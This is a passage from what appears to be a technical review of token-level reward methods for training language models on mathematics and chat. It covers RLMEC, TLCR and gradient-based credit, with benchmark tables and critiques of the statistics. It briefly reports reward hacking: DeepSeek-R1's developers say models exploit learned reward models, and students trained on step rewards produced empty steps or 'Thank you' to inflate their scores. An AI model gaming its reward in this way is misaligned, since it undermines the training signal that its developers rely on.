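$$\nabla J = \sum_t \min\big(\rho_t R_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,R_t\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

As before, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter student and 0.4 for the larger one.

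This looks like PPO but behaves differently if the code follows the formula. PPO clips the objective, which can reduce a token's gradient to zero. Chen and colleagues describe clipping the coefficient of the gradient instead, which leaves it nonzero, so the token still affects the update.

Suppose training has cut a token's probability from 90% to 9%, so that $\rho_t$ is 0.1, and the token's reward is −0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, PPO would stop pushing the probability down. Without clipping, the coefficient would have shrunk to −0.01. RLMEC's formula takes the smaller of −0.01 and −0.07, which is −0.07, so it keeps pushing the probability down at 70% of the original strength, however unlikely the token becomes. FIGA's penalty has the same weakness, and penalising unlikely tokens caused most of the harm there. RLMEC limits the harm by using small rewards and a single pass through the data,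 and its imitation term pulls the student towards usable text.

For that term, the reward model writes out a full correction $\tilde y$ of each wrong answer, and the student learns to produce it from the question alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imitation}} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})$$

RLMEC uses the Levenshtein alignment here to set token weights. Tokens that the rewrite added or substituted get a weight of $\gamma$, and tokens it kept get $\phi\gamma$, where $\phi$ reduces the weight of unimportant tokens. In the apple problem with only the numbers corrected, the two 9s get $\gamma$ and the other 15 tokens get $\phi\gamma$. FIGA's best setting gave kept tokens zero weight.

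The alignment marks the consequences of an error as well as the error itself, but this does no harm during imitation. The student copies the final 9 after a line that reads "15 - 6 = 9", so the extra weight reinforces consistency. The same two marks would be doubtful as a penalty, but RLMEC uses them only for imitation, where they are useful.

When Chen and colleagues removed the imitation term, the student's performance in mathematics collapsed, so the token-level rewards in this form cannot train a student by themselves.

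### The size of the reward model

Chen and colleagues trained each student with reward models of both sizes. The figures are average accuracies on four question-answering tests and four mathematics tests.

| Student | Reward model | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 62.12 | 38.23 |
| 7B | 13B | 61.32 | 37.46 |
| 13B | 7B | 66.40 | 43.74 |
| 13B | 13B | 68.61 | 44.31 |

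In all four comparisons, the student does better with the reward model that shares its backbone. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model's feedback is more suitable because its distribution is similar to the student's. For the larger student, a simpler explanation is size, since its matching reward model is also the bigger one. The smaller student is a better test of their suggestion, because its matching reward model beat one with nearly twice as many parameters.

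The margin in that test is only about 0.8 points on each kind of task. With this number of test questions, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points from chance alone, not counting variation between training runs. The result is decent evidence that a larger reward model isn't needed, but weak evidence that it is worse.

If the advantage is real, it could have at least two causes. A reward model with the student's weights is more likely to accept the student's phrasing, so fewer of its penalties may fall on style. Its rewrites may also be closer to what the student would write and therefore easier to imitate, as FIGA's comparison of revisions with reference answers suggested. The experiment does not separate these causes, because changing the reward model changes both the rewards and the texts that the student copies. Training the 7B student with rewards from one reward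 model and rewrites from the other would separate them.

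## RLMEC against scalar reward models on maths and question answering

In tests by Chen and colleagues, RLMEC beat PPO with a scalar reward model by 2.5 to 6.4 points on both mathematics and question answering, at both model sizes. Most of this lead seems to come from copying corrected answers. Token-level supervision adds about half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison is also dated, because developers now mostly use verifier rewards to train models on mathematics.

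### The tests

The RLMEC experiments used separate student models for maths and question answering, all based on LLaMA 2 and with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The maths models were trained on 118,088 problems from the MathInstruct collection, and the question-answering models on 15,732 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and school science, such as which emotion applying for a job can cause even in someone who gets it (stress).

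Chen and colleagues then tested each student on four tasks. Two were what they call seen tasks, which used new questions from datasets that had also supplied training questions. The other two came from unseen datasets.

| | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | ECQA (common sense), QASC (science) | OpenBookQA (science), ARC-Easy (science) |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) | SVAMP (short word problems), mathematical part of MMLU |

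The students had already been fine-tuned on the training questions. Another round of ordinary fine-tuning therefore changed the 7B averages by no more than 0.2 points, so a method had to add something beyond that to improve them.

### The lead over PPO

The table gives average accuracy separately for the four maths tests and the four question answering tests. Vanilla PPO omits the value function used in the version with a critic.

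| Method | Question answering, 7B | Mathematics, 7B | Question answering, 13B | Mathematics, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| Vanilla PPO | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| PPO with a critic | 58.58 | 36.36 | – | – |
| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| FIGA | 54.88 | – | 55.15 | – |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about one point from the choice of test questions. RLMEC leads vanilla PPO by 6.43, 2.45, 4.00 and 3.45 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these leads.

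But PPO is a weak baseline here, because it left all four students slightly or clearly worse, while RLMEC improved its students by 1.3 to 3.9 points. RLMEC's largest lead was on question answering at 7B, and half of it comes from PPO's loss of 3.20 points. PPO's settings or the reward may have caused the losses, but the paper reports neither the accuracy of the scalar reward model nor any tuning of PPO. At 7B, adding a critic to PPO recovered most of the loss on question answering and about half of it on mathematics, which cut RLMEC's leads to 3.5 and 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues did not run that version at 13B.

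DPO improved question answering but severely harmed the student models trained on mathematics. Chen and colleagues blame its hard labels, which treat one answer as good and the other as bad even when the pair is of poor quality. The squeezing effect, in which lowering an unlikely token's probability also lowers the probabilities of its alternatives, may have contributed.

FIGA did worse than the untrained student on question answering, lowering the 13B model's ECQA score from 76.12 to 61.21. The RLMEC paper reports no mathematics scores for FIGA. Zhao and Wen worked on both methods, so unfamiliarity with FIGA is unlikely to explain the result. However, FIGA was built for open-ended answers, and the RLMEC paper does not explain how FIGA's data selection and revision prompts were applied to multiple-choice questions.

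### What copying the corrections achieves

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers from the student and trains it to copy the correct ones. It is a better baseline than PPO because RLMEC also has an imitation term. Chen and colleagues ran three further versions of this baseline that add other correct text to the student's own answers.

| Text the student copies | Question answering, 7B | Mathematics, 7B | Question answering, 13B | Mathematics, 13B |
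|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| Those and the reference solutions | 60.43 | 36.69 | 65.90 | 42.93 |
| Those and Claude 2's rewrites | 60.76 | 37.62 | 66.05 | 43.13 |
| Those and the reward model's rewrites | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.69 |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

(The paper prints 42.96 for the reward model's rewrites on 13B mathematics, but the four scores behind it average 42.69.)

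On mathematics at 7B, a model trained to copy the reward model's rewrites scores 38.12, 0.11 points below RLMEC, and does slightly better than RLMEC on GSM8K and MATH. RLMEC leads this baseline by 1.27 points on question answering at 7B, and by 2.31 and 1.62 points at 13B. The 13B results suggest that RLMEC adds something beyond the extra text, though each lead is only around two standard errors.

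The ablation on the 13B students, which covers four of the eight tests, separates the effects of the parts more directly. The last column repeats vanilla PPO's scores for comparison.

| Test | Full RLMEC | No token-level supervision | Imitation term only | No imitation term | Vanilla PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.49 | 78.81 | 77.85 | 74.34 | 76.34 |
| ARC-Easy | 65.19 | 64.52 | 64.18 | 61.32 | 62.29 |
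| GSM8K | 58.15 | 58.38 | 58.56 | 7.35 | 53.45 |
| MMLU mathematics | 45.07 | 44.45 | 43.84 | 20.12 | 43.12 |

On GSM8K the imitation term alone scores higher than the full method. Across the four tests, RLMEC leads vanilla PPO by an average of 3.2 points, and the imitation term alone leads it by 2.3. Subtracting the second column from the first shows what token-level supervision adds:

| Test | Questions | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Standard error of one score |
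|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 2,194 | +0.68 | +15 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | +0.67 | +16 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −0.23 | −3 | 1.4 |
| MMLU mathematics | 974 | +0.62 | +6 | 1.6 |

Every gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score. That comparison slightly overstates the noise, because both students answer the same questions and will often be right or wrong together. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions, the net difference would have a standard error of about 32 questions over the four tests. Token-level supervision gained 34, which is compatible with a small benefit or none, even before counting variation between training runs.

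The reinforcement learning term as a whole adds more. The full method answers about 67 more questions correctly than the imitation term alone, or roughly two standard errors on the same assumption. About half of that gain remains without token-level supervision. The paper does not describe the substitute reward used in that run or specify whether the imitation term keeps its token weights.

Those weights could help explain why the imitation term alone beats fine-tuning on the student's correct answers and the same reward model's rewrites by 1.0 to 1.2 points on each of the four tests. If the weights were still applied in that run, the edit diff may have helped by marking which tokens of the correction to copy, as it did in FIGA.

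Removing the imitation term has by far the largest effect. GSM8K falls to 7.35 and MMLU mathematics to 20.12, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the space of possible answers being too large for the student to find correct ones through rewards alone. But the student started at 56.63 on GSM8K, so it could already solve more than half the problems. Difficulty finding correct answers might stop it from improving, but would not make its scores fall this far. Unstable penalties are a more likely cause, because RLMEC's clipping rule keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely.

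Vanilla PPO has no imitation term either, so RLMEC without one is arguably its closest counterpart. PPO wins that comparison on all four tests.

### Advantages that PPO lacked

The fine-tuning runs on rewrites had help from a stronger model like Claude 2, while PPO did not, which is another reason to prefer those runs as a baseline.

A conventional scalar reward model also lacks the reference solution that RLMEC's reward model is given. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, show how much a reference solution can help without token-level credit. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using GRPO, rewarding the final answer in one run and the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution in another. Accuracy was 53.75% in the first run and 63.73% in the second.

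Palandye and colleagues call this a process reward, but it is one number for the whole answer, so the ten extra points come from a more informative score. However, a mixture with 10% weight on the steps scored 49.30%, below the run that ignored them, and the step-only student's reasoning was sound in 22% of 45 sampled answers, against 40% for the student whose reward ignored the steps. Still, a scalar reward with access to RLMEC's reference solutions might have closed much of the gap.

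RLMEC's reward limits also depend on whether the answer is right, whereas vanilla PPO used only its scalar model's estimate. Running PPO with a verifier reward would have given both methods this information.

Finally, no run omits the minimal-edit instruction. A run in which Claude 2 corrected the same answers freely would show whether short edits produce better rewards or better text to copy. The closest evidence compares the reward model's rewrites with the reference solutions, which also give the student a correct text. The rewrites scored 0.4 points higher on question answering at both model sizes and 1.4 points higher on mathematics at 7B, but slightly lower on mathematics at 13B. FIGA showed a much larger advantage for revisions over references, but neither experiment varied the instruction.

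### Unseen tasks and later errors

Chen and colleagues argue that RLMEC's main benefit is better generalisation, because focusing on mistakes should avoid training the student to reproduce the wording of its training set. Their 7B results fit this argument. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly lowered scores on OpenBookQA and SVAMP, while RLMEC improved scores on all four unseen tasks.

After fine-tuning, the model answered two fewer questions correctly on OpenBookQA and six fewer on SVAMP. At 13B, the same fine-tuning raised the scores by 2.6 and 4.5 points, respectively. These results are poor evidence that ordinary fine-tuning overfits.

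RLMEC's own gains are more persuasive. They are larger on unseen tasks than on seen ones, averaging 2.8 points compared with 1.7 at 7B, and 4.5 compared with 2.7 at 13B. Fine-tuning on the reward model's rewrites doesn't show this pattern at 7B and shows it only slightly at 13B. RLMEC's advantage over that baseline is also larger on unseen tasks, at 1.2 points compared with 0.2 at 7B, and 2.6 compared with 1.3 at 13B. If RLMEC has a benefit beyond imitation, these larger gains on unseen tasks are probably the best evidence of it.

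The ablation only partly supports the idea. Adding reinforcement learning to the imitation term raised the score on MMLU mathematics, an unseen task, by 1.2 points and lowered it on GSM8K, a seen task, by 0.4. Chen and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting. But in question answering, the seen task improved more, with a gain of 1.6 points on ECQA compared with 1.0 on the unseen ARC-Easy.

Chen and colleagues also examined where solutions first go wrong. After RLMEC training, fewer solutions had their first error more than seven steps before the final answer, and more had it exactly seven steps before. Other methods produced no consistent shift. They conclude that the student learns to fix its early mistakes, so the first remaining error comes later.

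A useful token-level penalty should produce this pattern, but so could a change in solution length. Errors are located by counting back from the final answer, so an error looks later whenever the student writes fewer steps after it. The result also comes from the complete method, and training a student only to imitate corrected solutions would presumably reduce early mistakes too. Counting errors from the start of the solution and comparing against an imitation-only student would be more convincing.

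Chen and colleagues also found that the 7B student fitted its question-answering training set within about 120 steps, faster than with DPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. That shows efficient use of the training data, though the extra corrected answers could also account for the speed.

### From scalar reward models to verifiers

RLMEC appeared while scalar reward models were still common in training language models for maths. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeekMath combined GRPO with a reward model that judged whole answers, and Qwen2.5-Math used such a model together with rules that checked the answer.

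By the end of 2024 some developers had stopped using the scalar reward model's score. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, compares a verifier reward alone with the same reward plus a scalar model's score on GSM8K. The verifier reward alone did better, and adding the score made results noisier. The scalar model was trained on general preference data, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from one trained on mathematics. A scalar model was still the best starting point for PPO's value function.

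The final verifier training gave modest gains. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a far larger improvement from training a model with GRPO, using only rules that checked the answer and its format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers rejected learned reward models for reasoning because the model tends to exploit their errors during large-scale training (reward hacking), and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. They kept scalar reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer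 training with them could also lead to reward hacking.

Many scalar models also judge mathematics badly, which is another reason to avoid them. *RM-R1* (2025) tests how often reward models pick the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50%. On mathematics, the scalar model Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 59.8% and InternLM2-7B-Reward 71.4%. Reward models that reason in text before choosing did much better, scoring 83.9% with 7 billion parameters and 91.8% with 32 billion. The scalar model in RLMEC's comparison was older than most of these, so PPO's results may have been worse because its reward was unreliable as well as coarse.

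The 2026 review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* states that mathematics and coding no longer need a reward model if a verifier can check the solution. However, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) still trains scalar reward models for reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH.

Verifiers have also changed, because simple rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a language model to check answers in science and mathematics, which improved results by an average of 2.0% over a standard rule-based checker. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check, and that either kind works for competition problems with numerical answers.

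A token-level method for mathematics now has to beat a verifier reward as its baseline. Chen and colleagues did not test RLMEC against GRPO with a verifier reward, but a similar comparison exists for minimal-edit distillation, a related method from 2026.

### Token credit from a reward model's gradients

A scalar reward model can provide token-level credit without a rewrite. It computes its score from the tokens of the answer, so its gradients can indicate how much each token affected that score.

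Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply the idea to a process reward model. Their method, P2T, asks how a reasoning step's score would change if a neutral padding token replaced a given token. Testing every replacement separately would be slow, so P2T estimates them all from one pass forward and one back:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

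Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model. $E$ contains the embeddings of the whole text and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's embedding. The approximation treats the score as a straight line between the two embeddings. Each token in step $s$, whose score is $R_s$, then receives

$$r_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}\right)$$

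where $\eta$ is usually 0.5. P2T adds this reward to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

Suppose the process reward model scores the step "15 - 6 = 8" −1, and that the 8 accounts for 60% of the total influence and each of the other four tokens for 10%. The 8 then receives −1.30 and the others −1.05 each. Every token in the faulty step is still penalised, whereas a minimal edit would single out the 8. P2T protects harmless tokens mainly through the step score. For example, if the opening sentence about Tom's apples scores +1, its reward roughly cancels the −1 that GRPO gives to a wrong answer.

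With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, GRPO with a verifier reward averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics tests. Giving every token its step's score raised the average to 50.6%, and redistributing that score within steps raised it to 53.8%. The second change gained 3.2 points with the same reward model, which makes it stronger evidence for fine-grained credit than RLMEC's ablation.

That gain is puzzlingly large, however, because in a step of 100 tokens the redistribution increases the average token's reward by only 0.5%. Halving its strength still gave 53.5%, and doubling it gave 53.2%, so a very small adjustment produces nearly all the benefit. The ablation gives one score per setting, and three of the seven tests are competitions with only 30 or 40 problems each, so chance may have affected the scores.

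P2T also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score. In a faulty step, it gives the largest penalties to the most influential tokens, including any that raised the score. When Wu and colleagues also used the direction of each token's influence, the average fell to 52.6%. The choice of process reward model matters about as much as the redistribution, with three alternatives averaging 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%.

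*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides an answer's reward among its tokens according to their contributions, which it estimates using gradients from a model that judges the whole answer. For mathematics, that model is a scalar outcome reward model. On five of six mathematics tests, the resulting student matched or beat students trained with three process reward models. It scored 77.6% on MATH-500, against 76.0% for the best alternative. No student in the mathematics experiment was trained on the same outcome score without dividing it, so the experiment does not show the effect of dividing it.

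The most recent of these methods also takes the student's probabilities into account. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from the fact that lowering one token's probability raises the others. Penalising a token is useful only if the reward model prefers the tokens that would gain. Their method, DATC, estimates this at each position:

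$$d_t = g_t^\top k_t, \qquad \tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau)$$

The vector $g_t$ is the change in the student's logits that would most increase the reward model's score, and $k_t$ is the change that would make the sampled token more likely. $A$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole answer, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights can be. The weights are always positive and average 1, so DATC changes the size of each token's update but not its direction.

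In the apple problem, suppose the student gives probability only to 8 and 9 after "15 - 6 =", and the reward model scores 9 higher. If the student samples 8, the size of $d_t$ is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the student's probability for 8. A wrong 8 at 60% gets about eleven times as much raw credit as one at 90%, because a small update can shift more probability away from the less certain choice. FIGA's filter instead targets confident choices, penalising only tokens above about 55%. Both methods give little weight to very unlikely tokens, which are the most dangerous to penalise.

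DATC beat GRPO in open-ended chat, but the gain disappeared when Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among each answer's tokens. RLMEC has no equivalent control, so it is unclear whether its penalties need to fall on particular tokens. DATC has no mathematics results, and it needs a student and reward model with matching vocabularies. In DATC's chat experiment, P2T with a scalar reward model did about as well as plain GRPO. P2T's gains on mathematics may therefore depend on a process reward model that has already learned to judge individual steps.

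## TLCR: GPT-4 edits used to train a token classifier

RLMEC's reward model needs a reference solution for every question the student trains on. *TLCR* (token-level continuous reward; Yoon et al., 2024) removes that requirement. It uses GPT-4's minimal edits as labels to train a classifier. The classifier then scores each token of a new answer using only the question and the preceding text.

In TLCR, the student never copies GPT-4's revisions, so any gain has to come from the rewards. The gains from FIGA and RLMEC are hard to interpret because imitation may explain most of them.

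### From edits to token labels

The training data are 112,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred one answer for being more helpful or less harmful. Yoon and colleagues used 20% of the data to fine-tune the student model (Llama-2-7B), 40% to train the classifier, and 40% for reinforcement learning.

GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers. It identifies why people preferred one, then improves the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. The preferred answer serves as a guide because "better" is hard to define for open-ended conversation.

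Levenshtein alignment then compares the rejected answer with its revision. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced get a negative label, tokens it added or substituted get a positive one, and unchanged tokens are neutral. If only the numbers in the apple problem were corrected, the two 8s would be negative, the two 9s positive, and the other 15 tokens in each text neutral.

The classifier also starts from Llama-2-7B. It outputs a confidence $p_t$ that token $t$ is positive, and training minimises

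$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where the label $z_t$ is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, each token receives the reward

$$r_t = 2p_t - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

This loss is lowest when $p_t$ equals the average label for a token in its context. Suppose GPT-4's edits make the token positive in a share $a$ of cases and negative in a share $b$. The average label is then $0.5 + (a-b)/2$, so the ideal reward is $a-b$. A word that GPT-4 adds as often as it removes gets a reward of 0, and one it adds in 30% of cases and otherwise keeps gets 0.3.

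The classifier can therefore average out random rewording, which FIGA's raw diffs cannot do, but not a consistent substitution, such as always replacing "gives away" with "hands out".

### Scoring without a reference answer

Once TLCR's classifier is trained, reinforcement learning needs only prompts, so the classifier must detect an error such as 15 − 6 = 8 without a reference solution. RLMEC's rewriter has an easier task because it can compare the student's 8 with the 9 in the reference solution.

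The classifier can sometimes detect errors of this kind from its own knowledge. In one published example, it penalises "Elon Musk" as the name of the chief executive of Mars, the confectionery company. In another, it penalises the last two digits of "2008" in an otherwise accurate statement about when the actual chief executive took over. Yoon and colleagues chose these examples, so they may not be typical, and recalling a well-known fact is easier than checking a long calculation.

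TLCR's classifier trains on the rejected answers themselves, so unlike RLMEC's rewriter, it also learns from text that follows an uncorrected mistake. In the apple problem, it would learn to label the final 8 as negative, even though that 8 agrees with the line before it.

PPO can make better use of this doubtful label than a method that penalizes each token separately. It credits each token with later rewards as well as its own, so the penalty on the final 8 also lowers the return for the 8 in "15 - 6 = 8", where the mistake began. In the waiter problem, the penalty would likewise extend back to the unsigned 3, which the diff misses. If PPO's value function predicts rewards well, it should cancel much of the penalty on earlier, harmless tokens.

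### Results in open-ended chat

The main test is MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Yoon and colleagues averaged results over three training runs. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between two models' answers to each of 805 questions.

| Method | MT-Bench score | TLCR's win rate against it on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student, no further training | 3.90 | 84.89% |
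| PPO, scalar reward model trained on GPT-4's edits | 4.21 | – |
| DPO | 4.33 | 80.12% |
| FIGA | 4.35 | 77.31% |
| PPO, scalar reward model | 4.68 | 77.19% |
| ReMax, scalar reward model | 4.76 | 66.65% |
| TLCR with fixed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 | 4.89 | 60.76% |
| TLCR | 5.04 | – |

The second row is the key control because GPT-4's help, which ordinary PPO lacks, could explain TLCR's lead. Yoon and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the same edits, treating GPT-4's revision as the better answer and the original as the worse one, and ran PPO with it. The student scored 4.21, which is 0.83 below TLCR and 0.47 below PPO with the original human preferences. GPT-4's edits helped only when they were used for token-level rewards. Neither FIGA nor RLMEC has such a closely matched control.

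This is a hard test for a scalar model, though. The two answers in each training pair are nearly identical, so the model learns to detect small differences, but during PPO it has to compare answers that may have little wording in common. A scalar model might do better if it trained on GPT-4's free rewrites, or on the edits and the human preferences together. The more demanding baselines are therefore PPO with human preferences, which TLCR beats by 0.36, and ReMax, which it beats by 0.28. ReMax also gives each answer a single score, but doesn't use PPO's value function.

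Gaps of this size on 80 questions are weak evidence. If GPT-4's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, the average has a standard error of about 0.28, although comparing models on the same questions reduces the noise. AlpacaEval gives clearer results because it has ten times as many questions. TLCR's win rate of 77% against PPO, and even its 61% against fixed rewards, can't plausibly be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But those comparisons don't include the control trained on GPT-4's edits.

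GPT-4 was also both the editor and the judge, so a student that learned its preferences would score well on both tests. A human evaluation reduces this concern. Five people chose the best of four answers to each of 100 prompts. The answers came from TLCR, TLCR with fixed rewards, PPO and the fine-tuned student. TLCR received 45.23% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected if all four methods were equally good.

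The derivation above suggests why fixed rewards do worse. A token's fixed reward is −1 or 1 if the classifier's confidence in that direction is at least 0.6, and neutral otherwise. A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a continuous reward of 0.2, so the fixed version can magnify weak preferences fivefold.

Yoon and colleagues ran no mathematics benchmark and gave no separate score for the ten mathematical questions in MT-Bench. Later work has tested other token-level and step-level rewards on reasoning, with mixed results. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) describes Q-RM, a reward model that learns token scores from preference pairs without token labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Q-RM produced the best results among the reward models compared. The student solved 93.48% of GSM8K problems and 64.19%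 of MATH problems in at least one of 16 attempts. GPT-4's edits may therefore be unnecessary even where token-level rewards help.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They tested four detailed rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none beat GRPO for the same training time. One reward, which scored each step by sampling continuations from it, was ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates but 7.8 points behind after the same training time, because the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. TLCR's classifier avoids this slowdown because it scores an answer without generating any text. It is still unknown whether the classifier would beat a verifier reward on mathematics.

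### What 81.4% accuracy measures

The classifier predicted token labels on held-out examples with 81.4% accuracy. GPT-4's edits supplied those labels, as they did in the training set, and people chose only between whole answers. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the classifier agrees with human preferences at the level of tokens.

The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the classifier predicts GPT-4's edits. If GPT-4 consistently rewords certain phrases for style, learning that pattern will raise the accuracy, so the test cannot show whether the classifier recognises mistakes or just wording that GPT-4 tends to change.

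One published example looks like the latter. The classifier penalises "samoosa" in a description of the pastry. Yoon and colleagues attribute the penalty to an apparent spelling error, but "samoosa" is a standard spelling in South Africa. The spelling doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so a student trained on this penalty would learn only to prefer the more common spelling.

The accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline, and the paper does not specify which tokens count toward it or how many GPT-4 changed. If neutral tokens count, a classifier that labels every token neutral could score well, because minimal edits should leave most tokens unchanged. If only edited tokens count, guessing would get about half of them right when positive and negative labels are equally common.

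A better check would be to have people mark the faulty tokens in a few hundred answers. Yoon and colleagues consider such labels hard to collect. They are probably right about chat, since people will disagree about which word made an answer unhelpful. Labels for mathematics would be easier to collect, because an equation is either true or false.

### Answer length under one-sided rewards

Yoon and colleagues also trained students without the negative rewards, which made answers longer, and without the positive rewards, which made them shorter. In both cases the student drifted far from its starting point and its text became less predictable.

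Both effects follow from adding up token rewards. PPO trains the student to maximise the return, which from token $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually at or near 1. The return after the answer ends is 0. Another sentence therefore never lowers the total and usually raises it if no reward can be negative, but can lower it and never raise it if no reward can be positive. For example, a useful 100-token answer in which five tokens get a reward of −0.4 and the rest get 0 has a total of −2, which is lower than the −0.4 for a short refusal with one such token.

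The problem was known before it appeared in language models. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse agents that are rewarded whenever they act as an expert would. An agent can follow the expert until just before the end of the task, then alternate wrong and right moves forever. If right moves are rewarded and wrong moves are not penalised, this gives a higher total discounted reward than finishing whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. If the penalty for a wrong move equals the reward for a right one, finishing is always better. If all rewards are negative, the agent learns to end the task as quickly as possible, whether or not it has succeeded. A language model can always do this by ending its response.

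Step-level rewards on mathematics have produced both kinds of failure. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a process reward model's scores to a reward for correct answers. The student learned to write many short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and became less accurate than a student trained on correctness alone. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that summing step rewards made training collapse after 25 updates. Counting only the worst step delayed failure until update 270, when the student began to write "Thank you" or nothing. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow.

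TLCR's classifier also scores from left to right, so it cannot detect that an answer has stopped too soon. Using both positive and negative rewards reduces the length bias, but removes it only if they balance. The published results suggest they don't, because answers from the ordinary PPO student averaged 17.0 under TLCR's continuous reward. No single token can earn more than 1, so this must be a sum over the answer, and it is well above zero even though that student never trained on the reward. A longer answer of the same quality would therefore tend to earn more. The classifier does penalise simple repetition, such as when an answer lists the first ten primes correctly and then repeats the list.

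This incentive could have inflated TLCR's results. *ODIN* (2024) warns that long, well-formatted but less helpful answers often deceive both language models and human judges. AlpacaEval later added a length-adjusted win rate, as *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) notes, but Yoon and colleagues report the unadjusted one. In their example about 1920s music, TLCR's answer is about three times as long as PPO's and breaks off mid-sentence. However, FIGA's answer is about as long as TLCR's, and FIGA lost to TLCR on 77% of questions, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

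### Penalising only the changed tokens

An edit diff of a wrong answer gives the student's text penalties but no positive rewards. Using those penalties as rewards in standard PPO would repeat the run in which answers shrank, because the student could avoid penalties by ending an answer early. FIGA and RLMEC avoid this particular incentive by applying each penalty only to its own token instead of adding it to a return.

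Summed penalties can also work if correct answers earn a reward. Gao and colleagues capped their step rewards at zero but kept the reward for a correct answer, and training became stable. But if a correct answer earns 1 and a typical attempt incurs 0.3 in penalties, the student still does better by giving up on any problem it solves less than 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that adding verifier rewards on just a tenth of the problems raised their student's average on five mathematics tests to 53.3%, from 49.3% with step rewards alone.

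Response length can be unstable even without summed returns. Ye and colleagues average their penalty over the tokens that the teacher disfavors, so a shorter answer does not automatically reduce it. When they removed the reward for correct answers, responses grew until they reached the length limit. They suggest that this reward keeps the student close to solutions that already work. TLCR's response length changed in the opposite direction, but training on penalties alone was unstable in both systems.

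Yoon and colleagues argue that RLMEC's reward model is inadequate and that the method therefore depends on heavy regularisation. RLMEC does depend on regularisation, since its mathematics scores collapsed without the imitation term, but the cause may be the way it applies penalties rather than the reward model. TLCR also uses a regulariser, which penalises moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. Its experiments do not include RLMEC as a baseline, and the two methods have no benchmark in common.

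## A correction model with no edit limit, and teacher refinement in translation

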